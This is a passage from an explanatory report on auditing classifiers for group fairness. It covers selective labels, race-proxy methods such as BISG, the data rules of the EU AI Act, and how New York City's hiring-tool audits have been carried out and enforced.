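The two models had learned partly from the same expert labels, so they made similar mistakes and agreed with each other more than with the experts. All 11 significant results concerned age. An auditor who had only the machine labels would have reported higher accuracy and presented a tiny age gap as certain.

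Juni and colleagues attribute the change to the smaller variation within age groups. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap shrank by about as much as the variation did, and their test uses only the order of the scores. The change is also smaller than "0 to 11" makes it seem, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the inflated accuracy. Before correction for multiple tests, the main age comparison had a p-value of about 0.03 with the expert labels and 0.003 with the machine labels.

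Machine labels can also exaggerate a gap. In an earlier study of breast scans that Juni and colleagues cite, labels biased against one group lowered the impact ratio from 0.87 to 0.82. Auditors need to know which test labels came from a model and what data that model was trained on. The same problem could arise if one language model labelled both the training and the test comments for a toxicity classifier.

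### Outcomes that nobody observed

Sometimes a label is missing rather than wrong. A bank learns whether a customer repays only if it makes the loan. Earlier decisions therefore determine which cases get labels, which researchers call the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes facing this problem as a student consultant to a company that made small loans. If the model rejected someone the loan officers had approved, he could check whether that person had defaulted, but if it approved someone they had refused, there was no loan and so no outcome to check.

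This can hide a gap between groups. Suppose 100 people in each group would repay, but the officers were much stricter with group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 100 | 100 |
| Received a loan from the officers | 80 | 40 |
| New classifier accepts, among these | 72 | 36 |
| True positive rate the auditor can see | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| New classifier accepts, among the rest | 6 of 20 | 18 of 60 |
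| Real true positive rate | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The auditor can still compare selection rates, which, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, don't depend on outcomes. To estimate error rates, the auditor can train a model on the people who got loans and use it to predict whether the others would have repaid. This works only if accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded features would have repaid at the same rate. They may not have if loan officers refused some applicants for reasons that weren't recorded, such as something said in an interview. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in such labels relies on unverifiable assumptions.

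### Lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, found a way to avoid predicting the missing outcomes. Their method, contraction, uses the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Take judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, with invented numbers:

1. The most lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them failed to return to court.
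2. The tester ranks those 90 by the algorithm's risk score and removes the 20 riskiest, which leaves 70.
3. The tester counts the failures among the remaining 70. Suppose there are 6.
4. A stricter judge also released 70 of 100 defendants, and 11 failed to return. At the same release rate, the algorithm does better.

The tester never needs an unobserved outcome, because the algorithm only removes people from a group whose outcomes are known. The comparison is fair only if cases are assigned to judges at random, since otherwise the lenient judge may have had safer defendants. The judges must also differ in leniency, and the most lenient one must have decided enough cases to give a stable estimate. The method can't evaluate an algorithm that releases more people than that judge did. It also ignores the ten defendants the lenient judge jailed, although the algorithm might have released some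 of them.

Contraction measures overall failures. An auditor could apply it to each group separately, but only with a judge who is lenient towards every group. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, instead estimated what would happen under a judge who released everyone. They used 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. A rota assigned 268 judges to court shifts, so which judge a defendant saw was close to random.

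For each judge, they plotted the share of defendants released against the share of those released who missed court or were rearrested. They drew a curve through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. From this, they estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if all had been released. They used the same technique to estimate the share of all defendants who would have done so and whom an algorithm would have recommended for release, which was 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Among defendants who would have missed court or been rearrested, the algorithm would therefore have recommended releasing 65% of those who were white (0.226 / 0.346) and 49% of those who were Black (0.213 / 0.436).

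The algorithm recommended releasing white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than equally risky Black defendants, averaged over people who would and would not misbehave, although race was not among its inputs. Three different curves gave estimates between 7.9 and 8.6 points. An auditor who looked only at released defendants would have found a gap 1.2 points smaller, so selective labels biased the estimate only slightly here. They could bias it far more where decision-makers reject most people, as employers do. The method also fills in only missing labels and does not correct recorded ones. Misconduct in this study includes rearrest, so any bias in whom the police arrest remains in the estimates.

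Without random assignment, the auditor can still give a range for the unknown outcomes. If loan officers refused 80 applicants whom the classifier would accept, between 0 and 80 of them would have defaulted. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) shows how to narrow such a range with a randomised trial of people deciding with and without an algorithm's advice. D'Amour explains that this method gives tighter limits than a comparison with the most lenient decision-maker alone.

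A lender can also approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. It will lose money on some of them, but it gets real outcomes for the people it knows least about.

### Guessing race from a name and address

Many organisations, including pymetrics, don't know which groups some of their applicants belong to. American credit card companies and car lenders must show that they don't discriminate by race, but can't require applicants to state their race.

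The usual American substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data to turn a surname and address into probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

P(race | surname, address) = P(race | surname) × P(address | race) / total,

where "total" is the sum of the same product over all races. Take a surname whose bearers are 70% white and 30% Black, and an area where 1 in 100,000 of the country's white people and 6 in 100,000 of its Black people live. The products are 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so a person with that surname in that area has a 1.8 / 2.5 = 72% chance of being Black. The rule assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

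*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examined the effects of using such probabilities to measure gaps. US regulators had relied on BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics had found that the method seemed to exaggerate disparities. Auditors can assign each person to a group if the probability passes a threshold, or they can count everyone partly in each group, so that someone with a 72% chance of being Black counts as 0.72 of a Black applicant.

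An example shows how each approach can go wrong. A rich neighbourhood has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and a poor one has 30 of A and 70 of B. The auditor knows only where people live, so the threshold method assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B. The first two policies in the table come from Chen and colleagues, and the third reverses the second.

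| Lending policy | Real gap | Threshold method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich area and no one in the poor area | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approve A at 70% and 20% (rich, poor), B at 80% and 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Approve A at 80% and 30%, B at 70% and 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

The threshold method exaggerates the gap because it counts B's successful members in the rich area as members of A, and A's unsuccessful members in the poor area as members of B. For the weighted method, Chen and colleagues proved that, with enough data,

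estimated rate − real rate = −(average covariance) / (group's share of applicants).

The covariance is between group membership and loan approval among people with the same surname and address. It is zero when these people have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. When a lender favours members of group A over their neighbours from other groups, as in the last row, the weighted method understates the gap. The method is therefore least reliable for finding a lender who treats similar people differently because of race.

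Real data show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues guessed race from location alone for about 17 million mortgage applications, then compared the resulting gaps with those based on recorded race. Applying a threshold to the race probabilities overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting by the probabilities understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a study of small-business loans in which weighting with BISG gave a gap of 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 points using race probabilities based on images.

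Guessing race more accurately reduces an audit's error, but adding more data does not remove it. *ℓBISG* (2026), which predicts race using lists of names for particular groups, derives a formula for the bias that can remain however large the sample is. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes a correction called BIRDiE, which assumes that a surname has no connection with the outcome once race, location and other recorded facts are known. That assumption would be false if a lender reacted to the surname itself.

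A classifier's output depends only on its inputs, which gives its auditor an advantage over an auditor of human lenders. If the auditor predicts race from all of those inputs, together with surname and address, people with the same values always get the same decision, so the covariance is zero. The weighted estimate is then accurate, provided the auditor can find data that show how race relates to all those features.

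### Giving a range for the gap

The auditor can calculate the range of gaps consistent with the records. Under the last policy in the table, the bank approves 77 of 100 people in the rich area. That area has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, so between 7 and 30 of the approved people belong to B. In the poor area the bank approves 23 people, of whom between 0 and 23 belong to B. Group B therefore has between 7 and 53 approvals, and group A has the rest of the 100. The gap could be anything from 86 points in favour of A to 6 points in favour of B.

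Such a range reflects the real uncertainty but is nearly useless. More informative proxies would narrow it. If each area were 95% one group, the same approvals would give a range of 44 to 64 points. A defensible assumption would also narrow it. If approval rates for neighbours from the two groups differ by at most 10 points in either direction, the range in the original example is 13 to 30 points. Group B is then at a disadvantage throughout the range, which may be all the auditor needs to know. Researchers have also used such ranges to study racial disparities in tax audits, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*.

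### Asking people directly

Self-reported group membership avoids these guesses, but some people won't answer. Suppose 60 of a group's 100 applicants state their race and 36 of them are selected, while 12 of the 40 who decline are selected. An auditor who counts only those who answered finds a selection rate of 60%, but the group's real rate is 48%. People who expect discrimination may be the most reluctant to answer. American lenders that ask must make clear that answering is voluntary and won't affect the decision.

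An auditor can estimate selection rates from an anonymous survey, because the calculation requires only each group's share of the accepted and rejected applicants. Suppose a bank accepts 400 of 1,000 applicants, and the auditor finds from surveys that group B makes up 20% of those accepted and 40% of those rejected. Then the bank accepted 80 members of B and rejected 240, a selection rate of 25%, compared with 47% for everyone else. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) likewise estimates group shares rather than classifying each person correctly. A survey is still biased if rejected applicants from one group are less willing to reply.

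Privacy-preserving methods may persuade more people to answer. In one old technique, randomised response, each person tosses a coin in secret. On heads they say truthfully whether they belong to the group, and on tails they toss again and say yes or no according to the second toss. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but

share of "yes" answers = 0.25 + 0.5 × (group's real share),

so 35% "yes" means a real share of 20%. The added noise has a price. At that share, the auditor needs nearly six times as many answers for the same precision.

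Protecting privacy does not correct errors in the underlying data. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes LinkedIn's system for measuring fairness without exposing members' race or ethnicity. The system uses BISG probabilities, and the paper acknowledges that errors in these probabilities can carry through to the final estimates.

Before deployment, a developer can recruit a representative test panel whose members agree to say which groups they belong to, although European Union law limits when developers may use such data.

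### Checking the labels before deployment

A small set of carefully labelled cases, such as the work tests described earlier, can also put limits on an error rate. In the recruitment example, suppose the classifier rejected 500 members of group B whom the managers recorded as unsuitable, including the 100 who were actually suitable. If the auditor tests 100 of the 500 at random, about 20 should pass, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. That implies that between 61 and 139 of the 500 are suitable, which puts the true positive rate in group B between 0.59 and 0.69, well below the 0.80 calculated from the records. The auditor should also test some people whom the classifier accepted despite an "unsuitable" label.

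Developers can use the same cases to train a better classifier. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) use a small subset with both biased and unbiased labels to estimate how often each group gets a wrong label, then build those rates into training. They warn against learning the rates from the biased labels alone, because several combinations of classifier and error rates can then fit the data equally well.

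Where no careful test exists, the auditor can compare several outcome measures, as in the health-cost case. For a tool that predicts reoffending, rearrests for violent crime are probably less affected by unequal policing than rearrests for drug offences. If a racial gap in errors appears only when the outcome is drug rearrests, biased labels are a likely cause, though the tool may also be worse at predicting drug crime. If the gap appears with both outcomes, unequal policing is a less convincing explanation.

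The auditor should report a range of results and the assumptions behind it, for example "0.80 if the managers' labels are right, 0.59 to 0.69 according to the work tests". Sampling error adds to any uncertainty from unknown labels or groups, so a report that gives only the sampling margin makes the result look more certain than it is.

Reports on incomplete data also need a baseline showing how much the results vary when the data is complete. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) repeatedly audited five ways of training a classifier on American census data. Hiding some of the group records from training changed which method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete records and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so they overstate the effect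 of the seed alone. Tomar kept the full group records for measuring the gaps between groups, so the result shows only how records missing from training affect the choice of method. An audit that also lacks those records when it measures the gaps could make much larger errors.

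## What do laws and standards require, and have required audits worked?

Most of the tests described so far are voluntary. The European Union has detailed legal requirements for training data and labels, but they won't apply until December 2027. New York City has required audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, so there is now evidence of how well compulsory audits work. Neither law sets a maximum gap between groups.

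### European rules on data and labels

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include most classifiers that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who qualifies for public benefits. It requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to manage training, validation and test data in ways that suit the system's purpose. The table lists the main points, with examples of questions a provider might have to answer about a hiring classifier.

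| What the provider must address | Example for a hiring classifier |
|---|---|
| Design choices, and assumptions about what the data measure | Why do past hiring decisions show who is suitable? |
| Where the data came from | Which employers' files, and from which years? |
| Annotation, labelling and cleaning | Who assigned the label "suitable", and under what guideline? |
| Whether the data are sufficient, and any gaps | Are there enough older applicants? |
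| Possible biases, and measures to detect, prevent and reduce them | Do selection rates or label errors differ between groups? |

The requirement to state what the data are supposed to measure helps expose bad proxy targets. Under this rule, the developers of the American health algorithm would have had to write down that they were treating low costs as a sign of low need.

The datasets must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 10 sets no numerical thresholds, so a provider can't tell from it whether label errors as common as those Northcutt's team found would be acceptable.

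Providers must document how they obtained and labelled their data and how they tested for discriminatory effects. Regulators can ask for this documentation, but providers don't have to publish it. Providers of hiring, credit and benefits systems assess their own compliance, so no outside auditor has to check the data before the system goes on sale.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), the European Parliament adopted the amending law on 16 June and the Council of member states endorsed it on 29 June. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been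 published* (2026) explains that the Commission had proposed starting the duties only once standards were available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Providers may therefore have to comply before the standards are finished.

Many existing systems will remain exempt after the duties begin, because a system already on the market is covered only if its design later changes significantly. According to Cuatrecasas, a provider that sells a single unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems don't change. The amended article doesn't mention retraining, so it is unclear whether a hiring tool retrained on new applications would lose its exemption.

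### Using sensitive data to look for bias

European data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. This restricts the data an auditor needs to compare ethnic groups. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing men and women is legally easier.

The new Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use special categories where this is "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias. It has applied since July 2026, well before the duty to look for bias begins, so that providers can prepare. They must meet all of these conditions:

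- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
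- The provider records why it needed the data.

These conditions protect people from misuse of their data, but they make audits harder. An anonymous survey can be enough to estimate selection rates, so a provider may have to explain why it needs more than that. The ban on access by others could keep an outside auditor from seeing the records. The auditor might instead send the provider a program to run and receive only group totals. Once the provider deletes the records, it can't use them to test the next version.

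The article extends the same permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. An employer can therefore check a tool it has bought. But the article explicitly creates no obligation for these organisations to look for bias.

### What the technical standards specify

Standards give more detail on how to carry out such checks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published several, and two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting others to support the AI Act.

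| Document | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) | Sources of bias in human judgment, data and engineering, and measures such as demographic parity and equal opportunity |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) | Ways to reduce unwanted bias in classification and regression throughout a system's life |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series (from 2024) | Measures of data quality, such as balance and representativeness, and processes for managing and labelling data |
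| prEN 18283 (draft) | Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias |
| prEN 18284 (draft) | Quality and governance of datasets |

TR 24027 is a technical report, which gives information without setting requirements. TS 12791 is a technical specification, so an organisation can claim to conform to it. The European drafts could have more legal force. If the Commission accepts a finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Following an ISO document doesn't by itself give a provider this protection.

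The ISO documents don't set a maximum gap between groups or a maximum rate of label errors. Each organisation chooses its own measures and limits, so two companies could follow the same standard while one accepts a gap of 2 percentage points in true positive rates and the other accepts 10.

This is reasonable because a single limit for cancer screening, loans and comment filters would make little sense. But when a company certifies that it has followed a standard, readers also need to know which limit it chose, and whether it chose before seeing the results.

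### American law outside New York City

Most American employers have no specific duty to test a hiring classifier, but they may still be liable for disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. Officials are also withdrawing the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and rejected applicants can still sue.

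The best-known private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let him pursue claims that Workday acted as the employers' agent, a theory that could make a software vendor directly liable for discrimination. In May 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to be notified of the age claim and join it. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

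California's employment regulations have applied to automated decisions since October 2025. They don't require an audit, but courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. Employers must also keep the relevant data for four years, which could let an expert re-examine a classifier after a complaint.

Colorado, by contrast, has replaced its 2024 AI law, which would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination from 30 June 2026. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools used in "consequential decisions", but DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it drops the duty to prevent discrimination. It also drops the required impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado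 Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the new law's disclosure requirements by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

### What New York City's audits must calculate

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bans employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had an independent audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

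If the tool sorts people into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The scoring rate can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 from group A and 4 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. The auditor would have to use the employer's real cut-off to find that gap.

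The city sets no pass mark. In one of its worked examples, an imaginary tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, an impact ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, an employer could publish these results and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This exception is meant to avoid unreliable results, but reliability depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the data. In the culture-fit example, four Pacific Islander men are 2.4% of the 168 applicants, so the auditor must include them. Three of the four score above the median, giving a ratio of 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a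 group of 1,900.

The audit doesn't cover age or disability, which are central to the Workday case. It also doesn't examine training data, labels or error rates, so it can't show whether the tool recognises suitable people equally well in each group.

Auditors don't have to report results for each position either. The rule lets them combine data from several employers, as long as the employer relying on the audit contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Combined results can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found.

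### How many employers published audits?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits in the autumn of 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample was mainly employers that hired graduates of one university, so the results are more informative about professional jobs than about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

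A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use such a tool or may have sent its notices by email. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many the law covers.

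Employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them, since the figures could help someone suing for discrimination. The team found 13 different audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, and only nine of the ratios were below 0.8. In a related study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

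### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every published audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This share is much higher than Wright's nine low ratios in 386, at least partly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, independently of the rest, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also be due to chance in small groups, and the city doesn't require a significance test to help identify them.

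In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants outnumbered those with complete records. To show how much this could matter, the team calculated each group's lowest and highest possible selection rates by assuming that everyone with missing information belonged to that group and that the tool selected either none or all of them. In one of the city's worked examples, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and the sex or race of another 250 people was unknown. The published impact ratio is 0.84, but with the White selection rate held at 52%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

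On this assumption, which the team admits is unlikely to hold in practice, 70% of the ratios in audits that gave the necessary numbers could have been below 0.8. When the team instead assumed that the missing people were distributed across groups like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even so, a published ratio slightly above 0.8 is weak evidence that a tool passes the four-fifths rule.

The data behind the ratios were often unsuitable or unexplained:

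- In 62% of the audits, the team couldn't identify the job for which the employer used the tool.
- Some employers' reports had many identical results, apparently because they relied on the same analysis.
- About 16% of the reports used test data in place of records from real use, which the city allows when there are too few real records. In one case, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores.

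If scores are random, the groups will differ only by chance, whatever the real tool does.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, a standard machine-readable format, and a requirement to keep old audits online. They also want auditors to examine more protected groups. A register would make audits much easier to find, but the city would still have to investigate to identify employers who wrongly decide that the law doesn't cover them.

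### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

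The city relies mainly on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's information line never reached the department. Even if every call got through, complaints would be a poor guide, because an applicant who receives no notice may not know that a classifier was involved and so have no reason to complain. The state's review also provides little evidence about employers that published nothing, because its 32 companies came from lists of those that had posted audits.

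Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. The department agreed to improve its handling of complaints and to seek technical advice. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to study why it received so few complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because the department had done little to collect such evidence.

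Fines may be too small to stop employers from withholding bad audits. A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones up to $1,500. Each day counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit can cost much more, so an employer risks less money by withholding a bad audit than by publishing it.

Nobody has established whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring. The published audits come from a small and probably unrepresentative set of employers, and there are no comparable figures from before the law. New York City's new *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

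### Can an audit approve an unequal policy?

Better enforcement would not fix an audit that starts after an institution has chosen what a system should predict. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that such an audit may "certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They call this "bias laundering", in which a political choice becomes a technical target and is then presented to the public with an auditor's approval.

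Their example is the algorithm that predicted health costs instead of health needs. Applying New York's calculation to it strengthens their argument. Black patients were about 12% of the patients studied but 17.7% of those the algorithm automatically identified for extra care. Their selection rate was therefore about one and a half times that of White patients, who would have had an impact ratio of about 0.65 in the audit. An auditor might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients, even though many of the Black patients it did not select were sicker than the White patients it did.

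Ragnedda and Ruiu propose four questions for every important audit: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. To answer the first, the organisation would have to name its proxies, explain why they represent its real goal, and say which alternatives it considered. Article 10 already covers part of this by requiring providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. But the provider writes that statement itself, and people affected by the system have no general right to challenge it before the system goes on sale.

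Required audits are still useful, and Ragnedda and Ruiu themselves consider them necessary. Someone has to test the data or the results to find that a sensible target has biased labels, or that a classifier rejects speakers of one dialect too often. Reviewing the system's purpose would not reveal these faults. Companies also have good reasons not to run such tests voluntarily, since the results may embarrass them or help someone sue them. Gerchick and colleagues could identify the weaknesses of New York's audits because the law had made some employers publish their figures.

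A weak audit could still do harm by reassuring people. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" even when group records were missing for most applicants, and found no published audit from that firm with a failing result. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring each summary to state which faults the audit could not detect. They could also require developers to record their candidate targets before training and give auditors the data to compare them.
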